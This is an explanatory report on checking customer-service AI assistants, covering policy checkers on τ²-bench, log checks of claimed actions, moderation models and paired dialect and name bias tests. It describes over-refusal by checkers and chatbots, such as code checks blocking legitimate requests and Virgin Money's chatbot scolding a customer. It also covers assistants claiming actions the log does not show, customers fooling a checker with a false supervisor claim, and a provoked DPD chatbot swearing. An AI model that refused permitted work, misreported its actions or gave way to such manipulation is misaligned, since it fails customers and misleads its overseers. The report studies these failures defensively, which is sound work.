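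This measure is demanding because every attempt must succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of four successes is p⁴, which is about 66% when p is 90%. The figure matters to a company because it estimates the chance that four customers with the same problem would all get the right treatment.

The formula applies to a single task, not to an average over many. GPT 5.4 succeeded in 64% of single attempts, and 0.64⁴ is about 17%, but it got 46% of tasks right all four times. This is because some tasks are easy for it and others are nearly always too hard.

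| Assistant | No checker | Code-only checks | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from refusals. With PolicyGuard, every assistant refused correctly in all four attempts at each of the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. Without it, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so on 18 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 23. On the 26 tasks that required an action, Claude's count rose from 13 to 15, while GPT's stayed at 5 and Gemini's at 6. An airline using GPT 5.4 with this checker would seldom break its own rules but would often fail customers entitled to help.

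The code-only checks, from an earlier system called ToolGuard, made two of the three assistants worse because they blocked too many legitimate actions. The checks examine only the requested action and return a fixed error message, and the assistants often responded by retrying blindly. With Claude, the number of action tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 13 to 5. This is evidence against code that has no access to earlier events, rather than against code in general. Sankar and colleagues' code reads the database and the event log, and it reduced their models' performance much less, although they used different models and tried each task only once.

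Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation matters by withholding it from a version of PolicyGuard that had the written rules but no checklist. GPT 5.4 then failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required an action, compared with a 26% success rate when the checker had access to the conversation. Without it, the checker had no evidence that customers had agreed to anything, so it had no basis for approving legitimate requests. It still got 99% of refusals right, so testing only refusals would have missed the problem.

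Using a separate checker also helped. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own requests with the same rules and checklist, it got 50% of tasks right all four times, compared with 58% with PolicyGuard. A cheaper checker, GPT 5.4-mini, reached 52%.

The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The improvement is statistically clear when the three assistants are pooled, but for some of them individually it could be chance. PolicyGuard gained only one task out of 114 on each of τ²-bench's retail and telecoms sets. Customers can also fool the checker. When the simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard refused correctly all four times in 21 of the 24 tasks, down from 24.

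An assistant can also get a correct result despite skipping a required lookup, such as reading a booking before cancelling it. If it skips that lookup in another case, it may cancel a non-refundable ticket. On the tasks that required an action, GPT 5.4 without a checker skipped a required lookup before about a third of the changes it made. With PolicyGuard, this share fell only to 29% for GPT 5.4, but from 15% to 4% for Claude.

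### Newer models and harder tests

Newer models have since taken the airline test. The *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 79.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2%, Claude Opus 5 at 78.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 78.7% each. On the *τ²-Bench* page of OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many suppliers' models, GPT-5.1 led on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%. These are average success rates, so they are best compared with the 64–82% that the assistants in Kang and colleagues' test scored on single attempts without a checker.

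GPT-5.1 is older than GPT 5.4 and all the models on that list. The scores are so close that the airline tasks probably no longer separate the strongest models. OpenRouter uses the benchmark to compare suppliers of the same model, not to measure what models can do. Some of the remaining failures may also come from faulty tasks.

The customer-service software company Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024. Barres, one of the benchmark's authors, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the new version corrects some of the old tasks and adds voice conversations and a test in which the assistant must search a large collection of company documents.

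The document test is much harder. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best text models score about 85% on a single attempt at the older kind of task. On the new banking tasks, Sierra reported about 63 percentage points of room for improvement, which puts the best result at about 37%. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may well do better. The banking result is more relevant to a company with thousands of pages of rules, because the τ²-bench airline policy is only 167 lines long and the assistant has all of it from the start.

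### Promises that involve no action

Neither PolicyGuard nor Sankar and colleagues' code would have caught sentence 3, because both examine requests for actions, and a model can state a false deadline without requesting any. The chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* also did harm by making a false statement, without requesting an action. Kang and colleagues suggest also running the checker on every message, which would cost more.

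The airline could also check promises the same way it checks actions. A model would extract each promise from the draft as a short record, for example "bereavement fare, request after travel, allowed", and the rule code would test that record as it tests a request to open a claim. The model can extract a promise incorrectly, as in Amazon's service, but the airline would have only one set of rules to maintain.

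### Comparing claimed actions with the log

To check sentence 4, "I have opened a claim for you", the checker identifies the action, the booking and the customer, and looks for a matching entry in the system log. The entry must show that the claim was opened, not just that the model requested it, because the request may have failed or a checker may have blocked it.

| What the log shows | Is sentence 4 true? | What to do |
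|---|---|---|
| No request to open a claim | No | Remove the sentence |
| A request that failed or that a checker blocked | No | Remove the sentence and explain the refusal or fault |
| A request with no recorded result | Unknown | Look in the claims system before replying |
| A claim on a different booking | No | Have an employee correct the booking |
| A claim on this booking | Yes | Check that the rules allowed it |

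When an action has no recorded result, the system shouldn't simply try again, because the first request may have worked and a second could, for example, pay a refund twice. Sankar and colleagues' program records every approved action before running it and adds the result afterwards, so an action with an unknown result stays on record and isn't run again automatically.

The log check has to come after the action check. Suppose the rule code blocks the bereavement claim after the model has drafted its reply. If sentence 4 is still in the draft, the airline will wrongly tell the customer that it opened the claim.

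The airline can avoid most such errors by not letting the model write these sentences. When the claims system confirms that it has opened a claim, ordinary software can add a fixed sentence with the claim number to the reply. The checker then only has to make sure that the model's own text doesn't say that an action has been taken.

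## Checking for offensive and inappropriate replies

A reply can pass all the checks described so far and still be unfit to send. Suppose the airline's model now gets the rule right and writes this to the bereaved customer:

"Passengers have to ask for the bereavement fare before they travel. You flew last week, so you've missed out. Next time, remember to ask first!"

Every statement in it is accurate, and it contains no word that anyone would think of banning. But "next time" can only mean the next death in her family. A checker can notice this only if it also reads the customer's message. Other kinds of unsuitable reply need other evidence:

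| Problem | Example in an airline reply | What the checker needs besides the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Insults and slurs | Calling a customer an idiot | The customer's message, in case the reply quotes it |
| Sexual or violent content | A lewd joke about the cabin crew | Usually nothing |
| Coldness or mockery | "Next time, remember to ask first!" | The customer's message |
| Remarks about the company or its rivals | "Our rivals lose far more bags" | The company's rule on such remarks |
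| Advice the company may not give | "You'll be fine to fly on that medication" | A list of barred subjects |

### Word lists

The simplest check compares the reply with a list of banned words and returns any matches. It has no threshold to adjust, so a company makes it stricter by adding words to the list or by matching parts of words as well as whole ones. Matching parts of words could block harmless replies, such as an airline's replies that mention the cockpit.

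In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested a word list and four trained models on public test sentences in eleven languages. Some sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted abuse in order to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or open insults. In English, the list flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. A longer list, which kept some very common words, missed fewer hateful sentences (45.7%) but flagged more harmless ones (70.2%).

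The test is deliberately hard, and a word list would raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary replies about baggage. All three authors also have ties to a company that develops a different kind of detection system. Still, a short list is worth having for the few words that no reply should contain, because it takes almost no resources to run.

### DPD and Virgin Money

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot to help him find a parcel. It couldn't help him or connect him to a person, so he started to play with it. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2024) reports that the chatbot swore when he asked it to, called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" and wrote a poem about its own uselessness. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI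 part of the chatbot. The OECD's incident database gives the same account in *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024).

A word list applied to outgoing replies would have stopped the swearing. It would probably have let the poem through, because a delivery company may need the word "useless", for instance to describe a damaged item. The replies embarrassed DPD even though Beauchamp had provoked them, so tests before release should include attempts to provoke the chatbot.

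Virgin Money, a British bank, had the opposite problem a year later. David Birch, a financial technology commentator, asked its chatbot whether he could merge two Virgin Money savings accounts. The chatbot answered, "Please don't use words like that", and threatened to end the chat. Hogg (2025) reported in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, also in Fortune, that the bank apologised, removed the chatbot and confirmed that Birch could merge the accounts. The bank said there was "more at work than just single word exception", but didn't explain what. The chatbot was an older one with basic language processing, and the bank's newer one didn't repeat the error.

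Here a check wrongly flagged the customer's message, which led to an insulting reply with no offensive words. A company can find such false alarms cheaply by running its checks on a few thousand ordinary messages, including some with the names of the company and all its products.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on texts that people labelled as offensive or harmless. It gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, was the standard tool for years and remains in service until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no help with moving to another tool. A company that switches must also choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 can mean different things in different classifiers.

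To set the threshold, the airline could score 10,000 replies that people have judged acceptable and find the score that only ten of them exceed. Blocking everything above that score would stop about 0.1% of good replies. The airline would then score a set of bad replies to find out how many would get through. A lower threshold catches more bad replies but also blocks more good ones.

Changing the threshold doesn't help if the classifier doesn't reliably score hateful text above harmless text. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged 51.8% of the harmless English sentences and missed 42.1% of the hateful ones. It scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The callous airline reply would probably score low on any such classifier, since nothing in it resembles abuse.

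### Moderation models with a fixed list of harms

A moderation model, or guard model, is a language model trained to recognise particular harms, such as fraud, threats or instructions for self-harm. Most read the customer's message together with the reply. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that returns 14 scores, one for each type of harm, so a company can be stricter about some types than others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one that returns a new score after every token of the reply. The model flags the reply if one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70, so it can catch both a single outburst and a gradual drift into harmful content.

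Three evaluations from 2026 tested such models on replies in English. The independent one is Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*.

| Test | Model | Acceptable replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues: 1,300 clear-cut cases | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| | Ministral 3B | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Lenin and colleagues: six public tests | HaloGuard 2.0 | 14.3% | 19.5% |
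| Ovalle and colleagues: their own test | Iris Content Guard | At most 5% | 6.8% |
| | Shieldstral | At most 5% | 34.3% |

These rows can't be used to rank the models because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, and Qwen3Guard's results on their replies give an F1 of about 0.98, compared with an average of 0.84 on the six public tests. Lenin and colleagues used HaloGuard's errors on those six tests to write extra training examples, so its figures may overstate its performance. Ovalle and colleagues created both the model and the test.

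On clear-cut cases, a small specialised model can perform about as well as a large general one. Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per reply, while GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds and cost about eleven times as much.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for customer service. Suppose the airline sends 100,000 replies, of which ten are offensive. A checker with Iris Content Guard's results would catch about nine of the ten and flag about 5,000 good replies. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 100 good replies, which an employee could read in a day, but it would miss more of the offensive ones. Published tests are usually too small to show whether a model can achieve a rate this low. Waibl and colleagues used 300 acceptable replies, and a checker with no false alarms among 300 could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1%.

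Guard models can also learn to judge the question instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this in an early version of HaloGuard, using 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but only one was harmful. The model flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in the rest. In most of its training data, harmful replies were harmful from the first word, so the model could do well without reading past the question. Training it further on such pairs and then averaging the old and new versions cut false alarms on the six public tests by 38%. An airline whose customers write about deaths and medication should test for this fault, because a checker that has it will delay kind replies.

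A more basic problem is that a guard model's list of harms may not include rudeness. Lenin and colleagues class a rude reply as safe if it gives no harmful help. By that standard, the replies in which DPD's chatbot swore were safe. This may partly explain why, in *SingGuard* (2026), one version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.84 on a multilingual set of user messages but only 0.52 on a set of toxic messages such as insults and slurs. A company should read a guard model's definitions of harm before relying on its scores.

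### Languages other than English

Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of HaloGuard on replies from 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. In English it flagged 4.7% of acceptable replies and missed 4.6% of harmful ones. In Thai the figures were 10.0% and 12.0%, and in Hindi 12.8% and 22.2%. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, likewise found that every family of guard models scored highest in English.

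A larger model doesn't necessarily close the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard models by presenting sentences as user messages. The smallest model missed 15.0% of hateful sentences in English, while the one with 8 billion parameters missed 8.6%. In Arabic, the share missed rose from 49.7% to 63.4%. The larger model missed 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it. Its false-alarm rate was lowest in Hindi, so a company that looked only at false alarms would have concluded that the model treated Hindi speakers best.

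Small samples can also make a checker's error rate appear to differ between languages when it doesn't. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a checker has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the test has 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average through chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, a company needs about 200 cases per language. It needs about 200 acceptable replies and another 200 bad ones, because it has to measure the two kinds of error separately.

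### Models that apply the company's own standard

A company may have rules that no general list of harms includes, such as "don't comment on our rivals" or "don't tell customers whether they are fit to fly". *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested moderation services on conversations that broke professional rules for lawyers. On three sets of rules, Microsoft's service caught at most 1.1% of the violations and Amazon's caught between 25% and 32%. A reply can break such a rule in polite, helpful language, which gives a model trained to look for violence or abuse little sign of a violation.

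The alternative is a model that takes the company's written rules, the conversation and the reply as input and returns a verdict, often with a reason. The rules in *DynaGuard* (2025) include "Do not give discounts", and its rule writers also worked from categories such as tone and brand consistency. Checking a reply this way takes more compute, because the model has to process the rules every time. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) ran one such model ten times on each social-media post, each time with the full policy and a question about a different type of harm.

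A model needs rules as exact as those a human grader needs, and the instructions for rule writers in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) forbid subjective terms such as "appropriate". "Be sensitive to bereaved customers" is too vague. The airline could write, "If the customer mentions a death, the reply begins with condolences and doesn't mention future trips." The callous reply breaks both parts. A reply that opened with "Sorry for your loss, but rules are rules" would follow the rule and still be cold, so the airline also needs examples of good and bad replies to the same message. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose developers test its output checks on such examples. The system also transfers customers to a specialist team if they show signs of vulnerability, which prevents some bad replies.

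The threshold is harder to adjust with these models. A program can compute a score from the probability that the model gives each possible answer, but Ovalle and colleagues found that the scores of reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1. In their test, GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model given a written policy, had the second-best F1 on replies, at 0.81. But when they raised its threshold until it flagged no more than 5% of safe replies, it caught only 48.3% of harmful ones. Rewriting a rule or adding an example may therefore work better than moving the threshold.

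General models also differ greatly in how strict they are. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same instructions and items, most of them user messages or short statements. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small, older models, but newer ones also need testing before their verdicts are trusted.

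### Dialect and mentions of minority groups

If two men ask whether they can book the airline's family fare and the model correctly replies that gay couples can, a checker may flag the reply because it contains the word "gay". Abusive texts in the training data often name minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat those names as signs of abuse. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, words such as "gay" and "black" caused many of the word list's false alarms and most of its few correct detections.

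Dialect causes a similar error. Sap and others (2019), cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The human labels in those datasets were already biased. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used open classifier scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic, on average, than text in standard American English. Ghimire argues that the threshold does more harm than the scores, because a single cut-off that looks neutral will block one group's ordinary speech more often.

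A company's model seldom writes in dialect, but it may quote a customer who does, and many checkers also read the customer's message. If a checker wrongly flags dialect as offensive, people who speak it could get slower or worse service.

Newer models have only partly reduced the problem. In 2021, four models wrongly flagged between 60% and 82% of harmless sentences in which people used a reclaimed slur for their own group. The smallest Qwen3Guard, from 2025, still flagged 52% of them. Across all the harmless English sentences in Sabadin and colleagues' test, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 26.2%, about half the older classifier's rate, but another guard model from 2025 flagged 60.7%. The test barely covers dialect grammar, and the dialect figures above come from older classifiers, so it is unclear how far current guard models have the same problem with dialect.

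### Who decides what offends

All these checkers depend on people's judgements of what is offensive, which differ systematically. Sabadin and colleagues cite a second study by Sap and others (2022), in which raters with more racist beliefs tended to be more lenient towards anti-Black language and harsher towards African American English. In the French part of the hate-speech test, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by a version of HaloGuard and attributed about a fifth to wrong labels in the tests and nearly as many to differences over what should count as harmful.

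An average rating can hide such disagreement. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) gives a scale for shop-chatbot replies on which 5 is fully polite, 3 is slightly impolite and 1 is extremely toxic. Suppose twenty people use it to rate the callous airline reply. Fifteen see only a clear answer and give it a 5, and the other five give it a 2. The average is 4.25. Another reply that gets fifteen 4s and five 5s has the same average, although nobody objects to it. A majority vote would pass both replies, so it would hide the disagreement too.

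If the five who gave a 2 had all lost a parent recently, the airline should give their ratings more weight than a simple average would, because bereaved people are the ones who will receive this reply. To find this out, it has to record relevant facts about its raters, with their consent, and compare the groups. Five people are too few to represent all bereaved customers, but their ratings are a good reason to ask more bereaved people. The airline then has to decide how many objections are enough to change a reply, and from whom, and write that decision into its standard.

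## Testing whether some customers get worse replies

A reply can offend by stereotyping the customer. If the airline's model complimented a passenger called Ngozi on her English, an employee could spot the stereotype from that reply alone. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* includes a five-point scale for rating such wording. Detecting unequal service requires comparing replies. One group of customers might get less accurate answers, more refusals, smaller refunds or more requests for proof. For example, the airline's model might take some bereaved passengers at their word and ask others for a death certificate.

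Comparing past replies to different groups isn't enough to show bias. If passengers in one group buy more sale tickets, which don't qualify for the bereavement fare, a system that applies the rules correctly will refuse that group more often. A paired test avoids this problem because both versions of a request contain the same ticket, dates and facts.

### Setting up a paired test

Before it sees any results, the airline chooses an outcome that it can count, such as whether the reply grants the refund, gives the right deadline, asks for proof or mentions the appeal. If it chooses afterwards, it may be tempted to report whichever outcome happened to differ. Refusals alone are a poor choice, because replies can differ in other ways. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave GPT-4 and a LLaMA model requests for career advice that differed only in the identity the user stated, and found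 differences in tone, hedging and politeness rather than in refusals.

The requests should come from real conversations, with personal details removed, because results from artificial sentences may not carry over to real requests. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models' preferences depended strongly on the sentence.

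Next, the tester changes one sign of identity, such as the customer's name, dialect, language, or stated age or disability. Everything else stays fixed, including the other person in the conversation. *RupeeBias* (2026), which asks models to recommend a price for a freelancer's service, varies either the customer's identity or the freelancer's and keeps the other neutral.

Changing only one thing is hard. A name suggests social class as well as race and sex, and no test based on names can fully separate them. A single name can also produce results that don't hold for other names in its group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that with one name per group, one of the models it tested would have appeared to rate every minority patient's pain higher than a white man's. The airline should therefore draw from a long list of names for each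 group. If it varies the language instead, a fluent speaker has to confirm that both versions ask for the same thing.

The airline also needs to know how much the model's decisions vary when nothing changes, which it can measure by sending some requests twice in exactly the same form. When it compares this variation with the gap between groups of customers, it must allow for the number of groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared scores for six groups of names in *AgentFairBench*. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest group by the typical difference between two identical runs, got about 2.4, and took this as evidence of substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is larger on average than the difference between two. For normally distributed scores it is 2.25 times as large, so nearly all of the apparent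 bias came from the method.

### Comparing the two versions

Suppose the airline sends 1,000 different refund requests in two versions. Version A has an English-sounding name and version B a foreign-sounding one. The decisions are as follows:

| | Version B: refund granted | Version B: refund refused |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: refund granted | 600 | 40 |
| Version A: refund refused | 15 | 345 |

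In 945 pairs, both versions got the same decision, so these pairs don't show which version does better. McNemar's test uses only the other 55. If names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B, and about half would go each way. Let b be the number of refunds granted only in version A and c the number granted only in version B. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / 55 = 11.4

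This gives a p-value of about 0.001, meaning that if names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one test in 1,000. The gap is 25 refunds in 1,000 requests, or 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Ignoring the pairs and comparing 640 refunds with 615 would give a p-value of about 0.25, which is no evidence of bias.

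Random variation can make decisions differ even without bias, so the share of pairs with different decisions, here 5.5%, does not measure bias. Random differences should go equally in both directions. If they account for all 15 refunds granted only in version B, they probably account for about 15 of the 40 granted only in version A, leaving about 25 that random variation doesn't explain.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that grade contact-centre staff from transcripts. When the researchers changed details such as the employee's name, past scores or politeness, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts also changed, depending on the model. These rates count changes in either direction, so they include random variation. Instructions to be fair made the verdicts only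 modestly more consistent.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 pairs are independent. If the airline had sent 50 requests 20 times each, the same formula would make the result look more certain than it is, because one oddly worded request could account for 20 pairs. Repeating requests helps measure random variation, but it isn't a substitute for testing new ones.

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the airline needs roughly

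7.8 × (share of pairs with different decisions) / (gap)²

The test needs about 690 pairs (7.8 × 0.055 / 0.025²) if 5.5% of pairs differ and the gap is 2.5 percentage points. It needs about 12,500 if 4% differ and the gap is half a point.

A company that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no bias, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. A common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. Suppose the airline compares standard English with five other dialects and gets 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.2. The limits are 0.05 × 1/5, 0.05 × 2/5 and so on, or 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first three differences are accepted and the fourth isn't, although it is below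 0.05. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted differences will be false.

### The Rufus audit

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind on a working customer-service system. The researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which answers shoppers' questions using product pages, customer reviews and other Amazon data.

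Earlier tests of dialect bias often relied on a collection of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had "translated" into standard American English. Harvey and colleagues argue that the tweets and their translations differ in more than dialect. The workers had instructions to spell out abbreviations, correct the punctuation and remove emoticons, so the standard versions are also more formal. Many workers also removed swear words, despite instructions to keep most of them. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more common swear words than its translation. If a model responds more harshly to the original, it may be reacting to the swearing. Tweets are also unlike the questions shoppers would ask Rufus.

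The team therefore started with questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. They converted these questions into dialect with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from a database compiled by 84 linguists. The team advises against using a language model for this step because such models exaggerate dialect.

The questions were in six varieties of English: standard American, African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean. Each variety came in four forms: as converted, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and in lower case without punctuation but with typing errors. The 30 questions, each in 24 versions, made 720 prompts. The team typed them into Amazon's app by hand, clearing the chat history each time. They didn't repeat prompts, because Rufus consistently gave the same answer to the same prompt.

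An answer counted as "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and as "incorrect" if it was false or didn't point to the relevant text on the product page. After correction for multiple comparisons, Rufus was significantly more often incorrect for African American, Indian and Singaporean English than for standard American English. It was also more often unsure for Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors made the answers worse in every variety, and more so outside standard American English.

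African American and Singaporean English often leave out "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a particular product contained "is" or "are", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the verb was missing, it failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. Indian English doesn't commonly drop the verb, so this fault can't explain the worse answers to questions in Indian English.

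The 144 prompts in this comparison seem to come from only six questions in 24 versions each, so the 69% is a rough estimate for shoppers' questions in general, though the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A fault this specific is still useful to know about. Harvey and colleagues think Amazon could improve the service considerably by training Rufus on this kind of sentence.

The conversion program changes grammar and some spellings but not vocabulary. Its database lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English, so many of the Chicano prompts were identical to the standard ones. Finding no significant difference for Chicano English is therefore weak evidence that Rufus serves its speakers equally well. Native speakers had checked the program's output for every variety except Singaporean English, for which Rufus had the most problems. Harvey and colleagues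 also caution that their results show bias against text in these dialects, which is not the same as bias against the people who speak them. They would have preferred questions written by speakers.

To see whether an outsider could run such a test faster, they built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. In more than 90% of cases, the copy matched the real Rufus in whether it expressed uncertainty. Like Rufus, it did worse with the other dialects. It had no access to product pages, so they couldn't check whether its answers were correct.

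There seems to be no published retest of Rufus, so it is unclear whether Amazon has fixed the fault. Anyone with the app could repeat the jacket question in a minute.

### Tests with real speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. Each participant received instructions for four shopping tasks from Sierra's original τ-bench, such as returning an order, and chatted with an assistant based on GPT-4o. A task succeeded only if the assistant made exactly the right changes in the shop's database and gave the customer all the required information.

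The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, it completed 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The difference between dialects remained clear after the team allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The assistant often took the right action but got a detail wrong, such as the item. This happened in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American English and 25.2% for speakers of standard American English.

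This is stronger evidence about real customers than converted text can give, but it is not a paired test, because the two groups were different people and may have differed in more than dialect. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations and attributed 62% of the failures to the participant, who had, for example, misunderstood something or carried out only part of the task. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people followed the study's instructions, which real customers don't have.

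Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18–34, the assistant completed 46.2% of tasks for participants in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, compared with 49.2% for speakers of standard American English. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 40 people per country, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

Companies often test their systems with a language model playing the customer, as τ-bench does. These tests can hide unequal service because their results may be least accurate for the customers the system serves worst. Simulated customers used polite phrases such as "please" in 39.2% of their turns, about twice as often as real customers did. Success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real ones by an average of 11.7 points for standard American English and 20.3 points for African American English.

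### Stated identity, dialect and names

If a system adds a customer's record to the model's input, it may also pass on her age or nationality. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stating an identity with suggesting it through dialect. They asked two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user said he was Black, white or Singaporean. In others he stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

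Qwen never refused. Gemma's probability of refusing was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. Nearly all of these refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt when it was already there. Haq and Saldías counted 630 evasions when the user said he was Black, 116 when the prompt was in African American English and 16 when it was in Singaporean English. They conclude that dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

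Most of these numbers fit a simpler explanation, that Gemma evaded less whenever the user didn't describe himself, with or without dialect. Standard English with no stated identity produced only 95 evasions. The study also used one instruction sentence for each dialect, written with a language model's help, so an oddity in that sentence could affect every result. A company should still take the higher refusal rate seriously. The safest course is to leave race and similar details out of the model's input unless a reply needs them.

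Other recent tests of names and stated identity found little or no difference. Morla and colleagues gave four models invented job applications, loan applications and medical cases with names that suggested different races and sexes. Across 7,909 decisions, the only consistent effects were small ones in hiring, where applications with white men's names scored lowest. The study of pain management tested 17 models on descriptions of patients. No difference by race or sex remained after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

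A study can find no significant difference even when one exists. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* showed that any differences in ratings of pain severity were smaller than one point. For decisions about strong painkillers, however, its first part had only six cases and couldn't rule out a gap of 20 percentage points. Similarly, if the confidence interval for the airline's refund gap runs from −0.4 to 0.6 points, the airline has good evidence that the gap is below one point. With an interval from −8 to 9 points, it couldn't rule out a gap of 8 points in either direction.

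### Refunds and prices

Priest (2026) ran the closest test to refund decisions in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. He took real complaints about banks and lenders from a US government database and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles. The styles suggested a younger or older writer, with more or less education and money, from a city, a suburb or the countryside. Three systems then chose between no action, a remedy without money, and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each gave a single answer, while the third system, Jev, gave a probability for each option.

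Complaints written in older, better-educated and wealthier styles did slightly better, but on 1,000 complaints set aside for the final test, every gap in the share of payments was below half a percentage point. The systems did respond to the facts of the complaints. Strengthening or weakening those facts, for example by adding a documented bank error, had at least 49 times as much effect as the largest style gap.

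However, individual customers could still lose out. When Priest compared two styles of the same complaint, the decision on payment differed in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and about 3% for Jev. With GPT-5-mini, nearly a quarter of the complaints got a payment in some styles but not in others. The average gaps between groups were small because most of these differences cancelled out. A bank that checked only for bias could therefore fail to notice that some customers missed out on money because of how they phrased a complaint.

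Part of this variation could have come from rewrites that changed the facts. Two other models compared a sample of rewrites with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for changes that could affect the decision and the other flagged 11.7%, so the true rate is uncertain. Leaving out the flagged rewrites lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of disagreement in this sample only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

The rewrites also came from two language models and may not match how such people actually write. A test with real customers' complaints could find larger or smaller gaps.

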